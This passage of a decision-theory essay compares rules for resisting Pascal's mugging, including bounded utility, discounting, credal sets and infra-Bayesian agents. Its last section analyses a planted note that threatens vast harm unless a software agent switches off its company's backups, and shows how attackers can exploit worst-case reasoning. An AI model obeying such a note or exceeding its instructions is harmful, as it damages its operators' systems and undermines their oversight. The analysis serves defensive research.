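With B = 10^12 and c = 1, the limit is 10^-12. At a credence of 10^-16, no promise has an expected gain of more than 0.0001 happy days, so Pascal keeps his wallet. At a credence of 10^-9, a large enough promise has an expected gain of almost 1,000 days, so he hands the wallet over. *Pascal's mugging* gave him a credence of 10^-16, so he needs a ceiling below 10^16 to keep his wallet. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that a bounded agent with a very high ceiling can still make choices that seem fanatical.

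With a ceiling, each extra happy day must eventually count for less. A simple utility function with this property is

u(x) = Bx / (B + x)

where x is the number of happy days gained. With B = 10^12, the first day is worth almost exactly 1, a trillion days are worth half the ceiling, and 10^18 days fall short of the ceiling by only one part in a million.

One argument for a bound comes from the axioms behind expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity chooses as if he were maximising expected utility. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that each of these conditions has a money-pump argument in its favour. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble with a small enough chance of X, and otherwise Z, is worse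 than Y. Let X be the uncapped St Petersburg game, Y one happy day and Z nothing. If utility is unbounded, every positive chance of playing the game has infinite expected utility, so no chance is small enough and continuity fails.

Hájek and Jackson remark that continuity is consistent with unbounded utility. That is true if the axioms cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, since the argument from continuity to bounded utility needs a game with infinitely many. They also note that experts disagree about whether utility is bounded. Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, is among those who insist on a bound, while Nover and Hájek have defended unbounded utility. A bound also removes the infinite and undefined expectations that arise in de Blanc's theorems and the Pasadena game, whatever credal set Pascal has.

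### What the ceiling costs

A bounded agent is nearly indifferent between outcomes close to the upper bound. With the function above, the step from 10^18 happy days to 10^30 is worth only about a million days. Pascal would therefore rather have 10^18 days for certain than a 99.999 per cent chance of 10^30 days, or of any larger number. Kosonen makes the same objection using lives. If saving n lives is worth almost the maximum, then saving n people for certain is better than saving any number with a probability just short of one.

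She also describes a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads creates a large number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In the second, heads creates far more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. Suppose that the first toss gives 10^25 happy days on heads and that each headache is as bad as losing a fifth of a happy day. For the bounded agent, no larger prize on heads can add more than a tenth of a day in value, so the agent chooses the first toss to avoid the second headache.

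Threats raise a corresponding problem for losses. Pascal needs a floor on utility to resist them, since an agent with only a ceiling pays the standard threat mugger at a credence of 10^-16. But with a floor, the chance of an extra lollipop can make up for an equal chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a floor, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. That seems right, so bounded utility is least plausible in the mugging that Gamma-maximin handles worst.

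Bounded utility also causes a problem when one person chooses for many. Suppose an official can either give each of a trillion people one happy day, or toss a single coin and give each of them three days if it lands heads. Each person expects 1.5 days from the toss, so it is better for everyone if each values days equally. But an official who applies the function above to the total values the sure day at 0.5B and the toss at 0.375B (half of 0.75B), so chooses the sure day. Kosonen proves more generally that combining a bounded decision theory with the view that total well-being determines how good a population is leads to choices that are better for nobody and worse for some.

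If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, remote history can also affect a bounded agent's choices. Suppose humanity's past was probably so good that the world is already near the ceiling. A plan that creates many happy lives if the past was good may then be worse than a plan that creates a few if the past was mediocre, even though the first plan is more likely to create anyone. Under Gamma-maximin, a ruined planet affected Pascal's choice only because the planet's fate was linked to the mugger's honesty. For a bounded agent, history can affect the choice just by containing a lot of value.

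### Ignoring small probabilities

Probability discounting leaves utility unbounded but changes how the agent treats very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it as a solution to his own St Petersburg game, writing that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", in the translation that Kosonen quotes. The agent still believes the improbable outcomes are possible, but gives them a probability of zero when choosing.

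Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton are modern defenders of ignoring small probabilities. Smith holds that in any decision there is some positive probability below which a rational agent may ignore an outcome, while Monton holds that agents should ignore such outcomes. Monton argues that a person lives only once, so she has good reason to avoid an act that will very probably make her life go badly, even if its expected utility is high. Hayley Clatterbuck's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, published by Rethink Priorities, illustrates the concern with a choice between a sure gain of 990 and a gamble that has a 0.1 per cent chance of winning 1,000,000 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble's expected value is higher by 0.01, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10.

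Smith argues that any standard for a practical activity must tolerate some error. A building plan may call for a board 10.5 centimetres wide and allow an error of up to two millimetres. Clatterbuck replies that a builder can explain why two millimetres makes no difference, perhaps because the fittings work equally well. But ignoring a tiny chance of 10^18 happy days makes no difference only if that chance didn't matter in the first place, which is the point in dispute.

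Discounters have set the threshold in several ways. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because that was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and reasonable men of that age ignored it. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, which he took to be the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. Monton infers his threshold from the $50 he would pay to play the St Petersburg game. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the game's expected value, so he must be ignoring everything after the fiftieth toss, which puts his threshold at about one in two quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16.

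Monton thinks that the threshold below which a probability can be ignored may reasonably vary from person to person. If Pascal adopted Monton's threshold, he would ignore the possibility that the mugger has magical powers and keeps every promise, to which he gives a probability of 10^-16. He would still have to take seriously the possibility that the mugger has magical powers, to which he gives a probability of 10^-15.

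### Objections to discounting

Kosonen objects that no threshold rules out all and only the objectionable gambles. An agent who follows Monton's threshold would give up any sure good for a one-in-two-quadrillion chance at a large enough prize, yet that gamble hardly seems more sensible than one with a slightly lower chance of winning. A vague threshold may soften the objection.

Another difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the probability of a car accident on the way to the shops is one in 100,000. A driver can divide the drive into stretches so short that the probability of an accident on each one falls below any threshold, ignore them all and leave her seatbelt off. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, concludes that this approach unavoidably depends on how the agent divides up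 the possibilities.

One remedy is to treat outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome, which recombines the accident into one outcome. This doesn't help with a game from Pruss (2022) that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some very large N. Every result has a different value and a probability below the threshold, so an agent who ignores all such results has nothing left to evaluate, although the game is clearly worth playing. If she instead ignores results only until their total probability reaches the threshold, she still has to decide which ones to ignore first.

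Under tail discounting, the agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at both ends. If N is 10^16 and the threshold is 10^-15, she ignores about ten results at each end of Pruss's game and values the rest normally. She refuses to pay in both muggings. In the promise mugging she ignores the 10^-16 chance of the prize, so paying is worth −1. In the threat mugging she ignores the equally small chance of the loss, so refusing is worth 0.

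Other versions ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, some of these lead to circular preferences. For example, suppose Pascal can get one or two lottery tickets by giving up one happy day for each, and each ticket has a 6 × 10^-16 chance of winning 10^18 days. When he compares two options, he groups together the possibilities in which they give the same pair of results, and ignores any group less probable than 10^-15.

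- One ticket is worse than none, because he ignores the chance that it wins.
- Two tickets are worse than one, because he ignores the chance that the extra ticket wins.
- Two tickets are better than none, because their combined chance of 1.2 × 10^-15 is above the threshold, and the expected gain is 1,200 days.

Because of games like Pruss's, a discounter needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, either gives verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or produces cyclic preferences. If he is right, discounting faces the same choice between recklessness and intransitivity that Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma poses for theories that aren't timid.

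Kosonen thinks money pumps may be the hardest problem for every version of ignoring small probabilities. They arise because combining gambles can push a probability below the threshold. Suppose Pascal ignores probabilities below 10^-15, and a device with known chances gives him a one in 1,000 chance of 1,000 happy days. If he wins, someone will offer to exchange the 1,000 days for a 10^-13 chance of 10^18 days. He would accept, because the new gamble would then be worth 100,000 days. But before the device runs, his chance of getting the 10^18 days is only 10^-16, which he ignores. He therefore expects one happy day if he keeps any winnings and nothing if he exchanges them. Since he foresees that he would exchange them, he will give up half a day now to prevent the offer, although he could keep the winnings without giving up anything by declining it.

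He could bind himself to his earlier plan, but then he would have to turn down an exchange that he preferred when the time came. The imprecise rules don't have this problem with known chances, because they then reduce to expected utility. Gamma-maximin has a similar fault when the mugger's honesty is in question, since in that case Pascal paid to avoid seeing a coin. Fanatics who accept stochastic dominance are also vulnerable to a money pump, so exploitability alone can't decide the matter.

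Ignoring what one knows to be false, as Pascal might if he knows that the mugger won't deliver, leads to the same problem as ignoring what is improbable. Kosonen imagines someone who knows that she won't guess all seven numbers in a lottery but doesn't know that she won't guess five. If she guesses five, she no longer knows that she hasn't guessed all seven. She will then exchange a modest prize for a ticket that pays only on seven, and she will pay beforehand to prevent the exchange.

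Small chances that each person ignores can also add up across people. In one example, an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, and a billion people can each fire a missile that has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone fires, the chance of success is about 63 per cent. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires. Discounters can reply that people should consider their combined chance, but then what one person should do depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away. In the mugging, however, any number of people could pay without making success likely, because the mugger either has the powers or doesn't.

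### Discounting unreliable estimates

Clatterbuck separates small probabilities that describe a known chance, such as the chance that a fair coin lands tails a hundred times, from those that express ignorance about how the world works. Her epistemic defence of ignoring small probabilities applies to the second kind. She compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence about muggers can't distinguish a probability of 10^-16 from zero, so a person may treat the two as the same when making a decision.

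Monton makes a related point by imagining a second mugger. The first promises Pascal a billion dollars, but Pascal wonders whether refusing will lead him to another who pays two billion. His choice depends on whether the second payout is more than half as probable as the first. Monton calls such probabilities amorphous and would set them all to zero, because nobody can weigh the immense number of remote possibilities against one another.

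On this view, the threshold for rounding down comes from the agent's evidence: she may start rounding where it no longer distinguishes one probability from another. The principle of maximising expected utility needn't change at that point, but she becomes less able to follow it. Clatterbuck admits that some arbitrariness remains, because the agent still has to decide how poorly the evidence must distinguish between probabilities before she may round.

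Her proposal comes very close to a theory of imprecise credences. She represents the blurred evidence by a range, for example from 0 to one in 900 million, and borrows from Sarah Moss the idea that an agent may adopt any probability function in their credal set when making a choice. If one function gives the mugger's claim a probability of zero, the agent may act on it. When there are only two options, maximality and E-admissibility already permit this for anyone whose range includes zero. The epistemic discounter also buys lottery tickets with known chances, as an imprecise agent does.

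The proposals differ when the range excludes zero. If Pascal's range runs from 10^-20 to 10^-16, rounding down to zero means he acts on a probability he has ruled out, and Clatterbuck concedes that the defence may not work there. She also sees a danger that the defence could permit too much. Anyone who takes some deterministic theory seriously may have a credence function that gives almost any event a probability of zero, and rounding down would then always be permissible.

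How the agent should use her permission depends on how bad each error would be. Clatterbuck considers a missile launcher whose chance of stopping an asteroid lies between 0 and one in 900 million. Rounding down seems reckless to her, because wasting money on a launcher is much less bad than losing the Earth, so she would act on one of the higher probabilities. But the same reasoning supports paying a mugger. The agent loses the equivalent of one day if she gives up her wallet and 10^18 days if she wrongly dismisses the threat, and the comparison is just as lopsided when the mugger promises a reward instead.

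Clatterbuck responds that rounding small probabilities down to zero becomes more reasonable when several remote possibilities favor different actions. This applies to Pascal if he takes seriously the possibility of beings who reward refusal. But if the probability of such beings and the probability that the mugger is telling the truth can vary independently over the same range, maximality permits him to refuse and Gamma-maximin requires it, without any rounding. If he considers only the mugger, Clatterbuck's advice about asteroids leaves him as vulnerable to threats as Gamma-maximin does.

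### Five tests

In the table, Pascal has a single credence of 10^-16 in the first three rows and the standard range from 10^-20 to 10^-16 in the others. The bounded agent's utility runs from −10^12 to 10^12, and the discounter ignores probabilities below 10^-15. The known chance is a ticket in a fair lottery with 10^16 tickets, for which Pascal gives up one happy day and could win 10^18. In the last column, Pascal has seen evidence that is a million times likelier if the mugger's claim is true than if it is false, such as the mugger twice naming a three-digit number that Pascal was thinking of. The promise there is again 10^18 days.

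| Rule | Promise of 10^18 | Promise of 10^21 | Threat of 10^18 | Known chance | Strong new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, unbounded | Pay | Pay | Pay | Buy | Pay |
| Bounded utility | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Don't buy | Pay |
| Probability discounting | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Don't buy | Pay |
| Gamma-maximin | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Buy | Pay |
| Maximality | Either | Pay | Either | Buy | Pay |
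| E-admissibility | Either | Pay | Either | Buy | Pay |

As before, the imprecise agents must pay for the promise of 10^21 days, and Gamma-maximin gives in to the threat. The lottery column may be more surprising, because the imprecise agents know the odds and so buy a ticket that will almost certainly lose. Whether that counts for or against them depends on why paying the mugger seemed wrong. Someone who objects to betting at long odds, even known ones, will side with the bounded agent and the discounter. But the discounter's refusal depends on how the tickets are sold, because she would buy a bundle of twenty, which has a 2 × 10^-15 chance of winning.

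Bounded utility and discounting give the same verdicts in every column, but they differ for other probabilities and amounts asked. The bounded agent would trade up to 0.0001 days of happiness (about nine seconds) for the mugger's promise, while the discounter would trade nothing. If the known chance were 10^-13, the discounter would trade up to 100,000 days for the ticket. The bounded agent would still refuse to trade one day, because the ticket is worth at most a tenth of a day to him.

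All six agents pay after the strong evidence, but some would pay on weaker evidence than others. The discounter needs evidence only ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. At nine times, the offer is worthless to her, and at eleven times it is worth 1,100 days. Gamma-maximin and maximality both require payment once the evidence is more than 100 times likelier. The bounded agent pays only once it is slightly more than 10,000 times likelier. An imprecise agent whose lower probability is zero would never have to pay, because of belief inertia.

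### Combining the approaches

Nothing stops Pascal from having both a credal set and bounded utility. Under Gamma-maximin, the worst that refusing a threat can do is to give an expected loss of b times the bound on losses. He therefore pays to avert a threat only if

bB > c

With an upper credence of b = 10^-16 and a bound of 10^12 days, the worst expected loss is 0.0001 days, and he can refuse every threat. But a single credence of 10^-16 with the same bound would protect him equally well, so the imprecision contributes nothing. It does harm if thinner evidence raises b. At b = 10^-9, the worst expected loss can reach 1,000 days, and he pays.

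Gamma-maximin uses the lower probability for promises, so any bound on gains up to 10^20 is low enough, but the bound on losses must be at most 10^16. The rule therefore needs a tighter limit on losses than on gains, whereas Beckstead and Thomas's doubts about a floor on utility would suggest the reverse.

Maximality gains more from the combination. It never requires payment, for a promise or a threat, when

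aB < c

At a = 10^-20, a bound of 10^19 is low enough, since aB is then 0.1. Neither the range nor the bound would protect Pascal alone. With the range but no bound, he would have to pay for a promise of 10^21 days. With the bound and a single credence of 10^-16, a large enough promise would have an expected gain of almost 1,000 days. Together they let him refuse however much the mugger promises. The bound can also be a thousand times higher than one that would protect a precise agent with a credence of 10^-16, so near-indifference sets in only among much larger outcomes. Because his lower probability is positive, he can still learn, and evidence more than ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false can oblige him to pay for a large enough promise.

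The combination permits Pascal to refuse but doesn't forbid him to pay, because bB is still 1,000. It also depends on the lower probability and the utility ceiling, neither of which anybody can estimate well. If the lower probability were 10^-18 instead of 10^-20, the same ceiling would let the mugger offer an expected gain of nearly 10 days on every probability function, and Pascal would have to pay.

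He could instead combine a credal set with discounting by applying the threshold of 10^-15 to each function separately. A function that gives the mugger's claim a probability of 10^-20 is then treated as giving it zero when he chooses, so maximality permits him to refuse any promise. He keeps the function's actual credence, though, and evidence can still change it. Once he has seen evidence 100,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, every function gives the claim a probability of at least 10^-15, and a large enough promise obliges him to pay. This avoids belief inertia without bounding utility, but he would again ignore known chances below 10^-15 and be vulnerable to the money pump with the chance device.

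## What would the defence require of an artificial agent?

The designer of an artificial agent would have to decide which probability functions to include in its credal set, and no obvious choice protects the agent from both promises and threats while leaving it able to learn. Researchers have worked out how agents can learn and act with credal sets, but they assume that rewards have a limit, and in their models the limit usually does more to stop a mugging than the imprecision. Having the agent follow instructions by default also helps.

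### A credal set for a machine

Pascal can leave the ends of his range of credences vague, but a programmer has to specify an artificial agent's credences. If the agent might find itself in any world a computer could simulate, a natural starting point is the universal prior of Solomonoff induction, which favours worlds that shorter programs can simulate. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the computer that is supposed to run it. Nothing singles out one reference machine as the right one, so a designer might include the universal priors of all of them in the agent's set of priors.

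The set of priors from all reference machines is useless. We can modify an ordinary reference machine so that it runs its original programs only when 100 ones come before them, and otherwise outputs a world in which the mugger is lying. The modified machine can still run every program, so it counts as a reference machine, but its prior gives the mugger's claim a probability of at most 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. If the machine requires 1,000 ones, the probability is below 10^-301. The lower probability across all reference machines is therefore zero, although no single machine gives the claim a probability of exactly zero. Like Rinard's agnostic, the agent may refuse every finite promise but must pay for an uncapped St Petersburg game.

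But the same construction works for any other claim. If the designer replaces the dull world with one in which the mugger keeps his word, the probability of the mugger's claim is almost 1. Evidence can't narrow the range, because for any record of past observations there is a machine whose favoured world reproduces the record and then continues however one likes. So the agent's probability for anything that might happen tomorrow ranges from 0 to 1. This is Vallinder's belief inertia in its most extreme form, and under maximality almost any action would be permissible.

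Suppose the designer instead picks three machines, on which the mugger's story takes 60, 75 and 90 bits to describe. The story's lower probability is 2^-90, or about 8 × 10^-28, so maximality requires the agent to pay if the mugger promises more than about 1.2 × 10^27 happy days. The agent can learn again, but the mugger can overcome its doubts by promising a large number of days that is easy to describe. The same is true for any finite collection of programming languages.

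A compromise is to admit every machine that can run a standard machine's programs using a translator of at most m bits. If the story takes 60 bits on the standard machine, its lower probability is at least 2^-(60 + m). With m = 100, a promise of 1.5 × 10^48 days is enough to oblige the agent to pay. Adding 10 to m can make the necessary promise about a thousand times larger, but the most sceptical function in the set then also needs evidence about a thousand times stronger to assign the claim a substantial probability. The designer has to choose m, and no fact about muggers or computers determines the right value.

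### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that uses credal sets with worst-case choice, starts from a different problem. A Bayesian agent learns reliably if one of its hypotheses is true. But the agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the programme's founders, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that such an agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". If the world contains the agent, or other agents just as complex, none of the agent's hypotheses can be a true and complete description of the world.

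Kosoy's answer is to allow incomplete hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a 2020 forum post she wrote with a contributor called Diffractor, gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is zero. Someone can believe this without having any opinion about the remaining bits. The hypothesis corresponds to a credal set containing every probability function that makes every other bit zero. An imaginary force called "Murphy" then chooses the worst environment the hypothesis allows.

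The agent doesn't assume the worst about everything, though, because it can also have ordinary prior weights for its hypotheses. If hypothesis i has weight w_i and credal set K_i, the agent chooses the act x with the highest value of

sum over i of w_i × (min over P in K_i of E_P(x))

This rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if every K_i has a single member, and to Gamma-maximin if there is only one hypothesis. The result of a mugging therefore depends on how the designer divides the agent's uncertainty about the mugger between the hypotheses and the sets K_i, as the table shows for an agent with unbounded utility.

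| How the agent represents the mugger's honesty | Promise of 10^18 | Threat of 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate hypothesis that he is truthful, with weight 10^-16 | Pay | Pay |
| One hypothesis, with a range from 10^-20 to 10^-16 | Refuse | Pay |
| One hypothesis, with a range from 0 to 1 | Refuse | Pay |

In the first row, the agent behaves exactly like Bostrom's Pascal, although it uses credal sets for other things. An agent that treats every story it hears as a hypothesis with its own weight gets no protection from infra-Bayesianism.

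Infra-Bayesian agents also have their own rule for learning from evidence. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) explains that each member of the set has a number called an offset alongside its probabilities. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds the value it would have expected from them to the offset instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

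Because of that consistency, an infra-Bayesian agent pays the mugger who tosses a coin before making his offer, whom a Gamma-maximin Pascal planned to pay and then refused. After seeing heads, the agent still counts, for each probability p, the expected loss of p × 10^18/2 from the tails outcome that did not occur. Paying therefore still has a worst value of −0.5, and refusing has a worst value of −50. The agent no longer has a reason to avoid seeing the coin, but it gives its wallet to a mugger who has only made it a promise.

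### What the agent can learn to guarantee

Kosoy proved that an agent can learn to do well by this worst-case standard in repeated choices known as bandits. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes an agent that chooses one of many options, called arms, in each of N rounds. Each arm has a fixed credal set over outcomes, which the agent doesn't know, and an adversary picks any distribution from that set. The agent's regret is

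N × V − (expected total reward)

where V is the highest worst-case expected reward that any arm offers. Regret is therefore the gap between what the agent earns, when the adversary does its worst, and what it could have guaranteed if it had known all the credal sets.

One of Kosoy's examples is a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed expected number of trips, but nobody can predict how they will divide them between the beach and the cinema. The program can learn the total and must plan for the worst division of it. Pascal faced the same kind of problem with Black and Grey, whose combined honesty had a known probability that they shared in unknown proportions. Under some conditions on how the credal sets depend on the arms, the regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows no faster than the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average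 regret per round shrinks towards zero. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case in which a learner achieves this in a reasonable computing time, and shows that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves them.

These guarantees need a limit on rewards. Kosoy assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and notes that any finite range can be rescaled to fit. But rescaling weakens the guarantees when a mugger's promise counts as a possible reward. If rewards can run from −1 to 10^18 happy days, converting the bound back into days multiplies it by about 5 × 10^17. The bound on average regret then falls below one day only after more than 10^35 rounds, even if every other factor in it equals 1. If the mugger can always name a larger number, the range of rewards is not finite and cannot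 be rescaled to fit.

The range also appears in the later work. Kosoy and Pathak's learner needs an upper limit on it in advance, written as a row of that many marks so that the time allowed for computing grows with the stakes. For the standard promise, the row would contain 10^18 marks. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes an example in which the agent moves between situations and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

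### Two arms and a trap

Aryal and colleagues implemented infra-Bayesian agents and describe their implementation as the first of its kind. The programs are small, and each chooses between two arms. In one experiment, the chance of a reward of 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent could pick either arm, depending on its prior, although Aryal and colleagues note that a uniform prior would also lead it to the second.

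The more revealing experiment involves a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the better arm. The regret figures fit a 1 per cent chance of that loss on each pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent has an exact prior for it.

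| How often the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

When the world is usually risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When the world is usually safe, it could gain 0.4 per pull, or 40 over a run, by choosing the better arm, but it misses nearly all of that. The Bayesian agents in the table choose greedily, but others that explored by sampling from their beliefs got similar results.

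The trap bandit is close to a threat mugging, because the agent gives up a small, fairly reliable gain on every pull to avoid a large loss that may not be possible. On the figures above, a Bayesian who knew which arm was better would pull it whenever the probability of a risky world was below 4 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent would avoid that arm even at 10^-16, because its choice doesn't depend on the probability.

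In this experiment the agent can never get less than −1,000 on a pull, but that bound isn't tight enough to change its behaviour. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agent would take the better arm only if the catastrophe meant a loss of less than 40. If rewards instead lie between 0 and 1, the worst a mugger can threaten is a loss of 1, and under worst-case choice the agent hands over any amount below its upper probability for his claim. That is almost nothing if the upper probability is 10^-16, and nearly everything if the agent's probabilities range from 0 to 1. As when Pascal combined Gamma-maximin with bounded utility, the bound protects the agent against threats, and the imprecision can only weaken that protection. A lower probability of zero is enough on its own to protect the agent against promises.

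A bound also has to be low relative to everyday stakes. A designer could fit 10^18 happy days into the range from 0 to 1 by counting each day as 10^-18, and the agent would still hand over its wallet.

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if he expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. The agent is told how accurate the predictor is and chooses among whole policies. It leaves the smaller prize whenever that pays more on average, which in their version is whenever the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate.

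A policy can matter in the same way if muggers approach only those they expect to pay. Suppose a mugger predicts with accuracy r whether an agent will pay, and makes the standard threat only if he expects it to. An agent that always pays loses a day with probability r. An agent that never pays is threatened with probability 1 − r, and its expected loss is then 100 days at the upper probability. Refusing is the better policy if r is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If he threatens to take 10^21 days, refusing is better only if his predictions are right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, so the agent can't rely on a reputation for refusing unless its behaviour is very easy to predict.

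### Agents that trust only their likeliest models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, derive a credal set from a single prior. Their idealised agent starts with its most probable model of the world and adds the next most probable until their combined probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward over those models is highest. It hands a decision over to a mentor, who may be a human, when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every policy has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and consults the mentor less and less often.

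At β = 0.95, a model in which the mugger is truthful, with a probability of 10^-16, will usually fall outside the set, so the agent ignores him. This resembles ignoring small probabilities, but it applies only to the probabilities of models. The agent would still consider its chance of winning a fair lottery with 10^16 tickets, because those odds are part of a model it believes. The agent also avoids belief inertia. If it sees evidence 10^20 times more likely under the mugger's model than under the others, that model's probability rises to about 0.9999, and the models in which he is lying drop out of the set.

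The setting that excludes muggers conflicts with the agent's main purpose, which is to avoid disasters that its designers never thought of. For any event E that is not too hard to recognise, consider a model that matches the real world except that reward stops forever once E happens. While this model is in the set, the agent won't cause E for the first time. If w is the model's prior probability, the agent avoids ever doing so (leaving aside what the mentor does) with a probability of at least

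1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in a million and the designers want 99 per cent assurance, they need β = 1 − 10^-8. The agent must then include every other model with a probability above 10^-8 and give each one full weight when looking for the worst case, so a mugger's story that reaches this probability counts for as much as a well-established fact.

Cohen and Hutter's agent still resists one kind of threat. Suppose the mugger says that all reward will end unless the agent does something it has never done before. Even if the agent's set of models includes the mugger's, it also includes one in which doing that thing ends all reward. The worst case for acting is therefore zero reward, and the worst case for refusing can't be lower because rewards are never negative. If the worst case for refusing is also zero, the agent defers to its mentor. The opposing model works like a rival mugger. If rewards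 had no lower limit, the first mugger could outbid the rival by threatening something worse than zero, and the agent would comply. This protection doesn't extend to familiar acts, such as sending a routine payment.

### A note that asks an agent to exceed its instructions

Threats are the natural form of mugging for a software agent, since someone who wants it to misbehave needn't offer it anything. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines a machine that values only paperclips. Someone who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the machine hands over a few resources, and a 10^-12 probability that the threat is real is enough to make it give in. The paper suggests that the machine might want to change its own goals to become immune to such threats.

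In a more ordinary case, a company tells a software agent to tidy one folder and touch nothing else. In the folder the agent finds a note saying that 10^18 happy days will be lost unless it switches off the company's backup system. Switching it off would be as bad as losing one happy day. The agent gives the note's claim the standard range of probabilities, so following the company's instructions is worth between −100 and −0.01 happy days, and switching off the backup system is worth −1.

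An agent that uses worst-case choice compares −100 with −1 and switches off the backups. It would do the same if the damage were worth 99 happy days. Maximality permits either act, so a designer can add a default rule to follow the instructions unless exceeding them is better under every function in the set. With that default, the agent leaves the backups alone. The table compares the two agents for other claims, with the damage still worth one day.

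| Claimed harm in happy days | Probability range | Worst-case choice | Maximality with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^-20 to 10^-16 | Follow | Follow |
| 10^18 | 10^-20 to 10^-16 | Exceed | Follow |
| 10^9 | 10^-20 to 10^-6 | Exceed | Follow |
| 10^21 | 10^-20 to 10^-16 | Exceed | Exceed |
| 10^4 | 0.001 to 0.1 | Exceed | Exceed |

In the third row, the agent knows less, so its upper probability is higher and a much smaller threat can move the worst-case agent. An attacker therefore gains by making his story hard to assess. The default isn't affected, because it depends only on the lower probability. The fourth row shows the familiar weakness that a large enough number still overrides the default. In the last row, there is decent evidence of a real emergency, and both agents act on it.

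This default is safer than Pascal's policy of keeping to the status quo. A pickpocket could change the status quo, whereas changing the folder leaves the agent's instructions the same. But the default is only as secure as the agent's ability to tell instructions from other text. If the agent mistakes the note for an instruction, switching off the backups becomes the default.

The agent can also take seriously the possibility that obeying the note will cause a vast harm. This is less far-fetched than a stranger who rewards people for keeping their wallets, since people who write such notes presumably often want to do damage. As with the mugger and his rival, the default then holds however large the number in the note, as long as the agent's credences in the two claims have overlapping ranges and can vary independently. An agent that uses worst-case choice will still obey the note if the number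 is large enough and the upper end of the range is even slightly higher for the note's claim.

Asking someone is often better than either act. Suppose that asking a manager uses up 0.05 happy days of her time, and that she could find out whether the threat is real and deal with it. Asking is then worth −0.05 at every probability in the range, so it is always better than switching off the backups. Maximality now rules out switching them off, and the worst-case agent asks the manager. The writer of the note can claim that nobody has time to check, or that the harm will follow if the agent tells anyone. Neither claim gives the agent more reason to believe him, but if the agent accepts either as part of the story, asking loses its advantage.

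None of this shows how an agent built on a language model would respond to such a note. Aryal and colleagues' agents are small programs with explicit credal sets, and Cohen and Hutter's is a mathematical idealisation. A test could give a language-model agent promises and threats of the same size, gradually raise the size, and include a lottery with known odds. An agent with a single fixed credence would start to comply at the same size for promises as for threats. One that chose by the worst case would give in to much smaller threats than promises, and one with a firm default would resist larger promises and threats. If the tested agent's answers didn't depend on the size, it would not be weighing probabilities against stakes in any of these ways.
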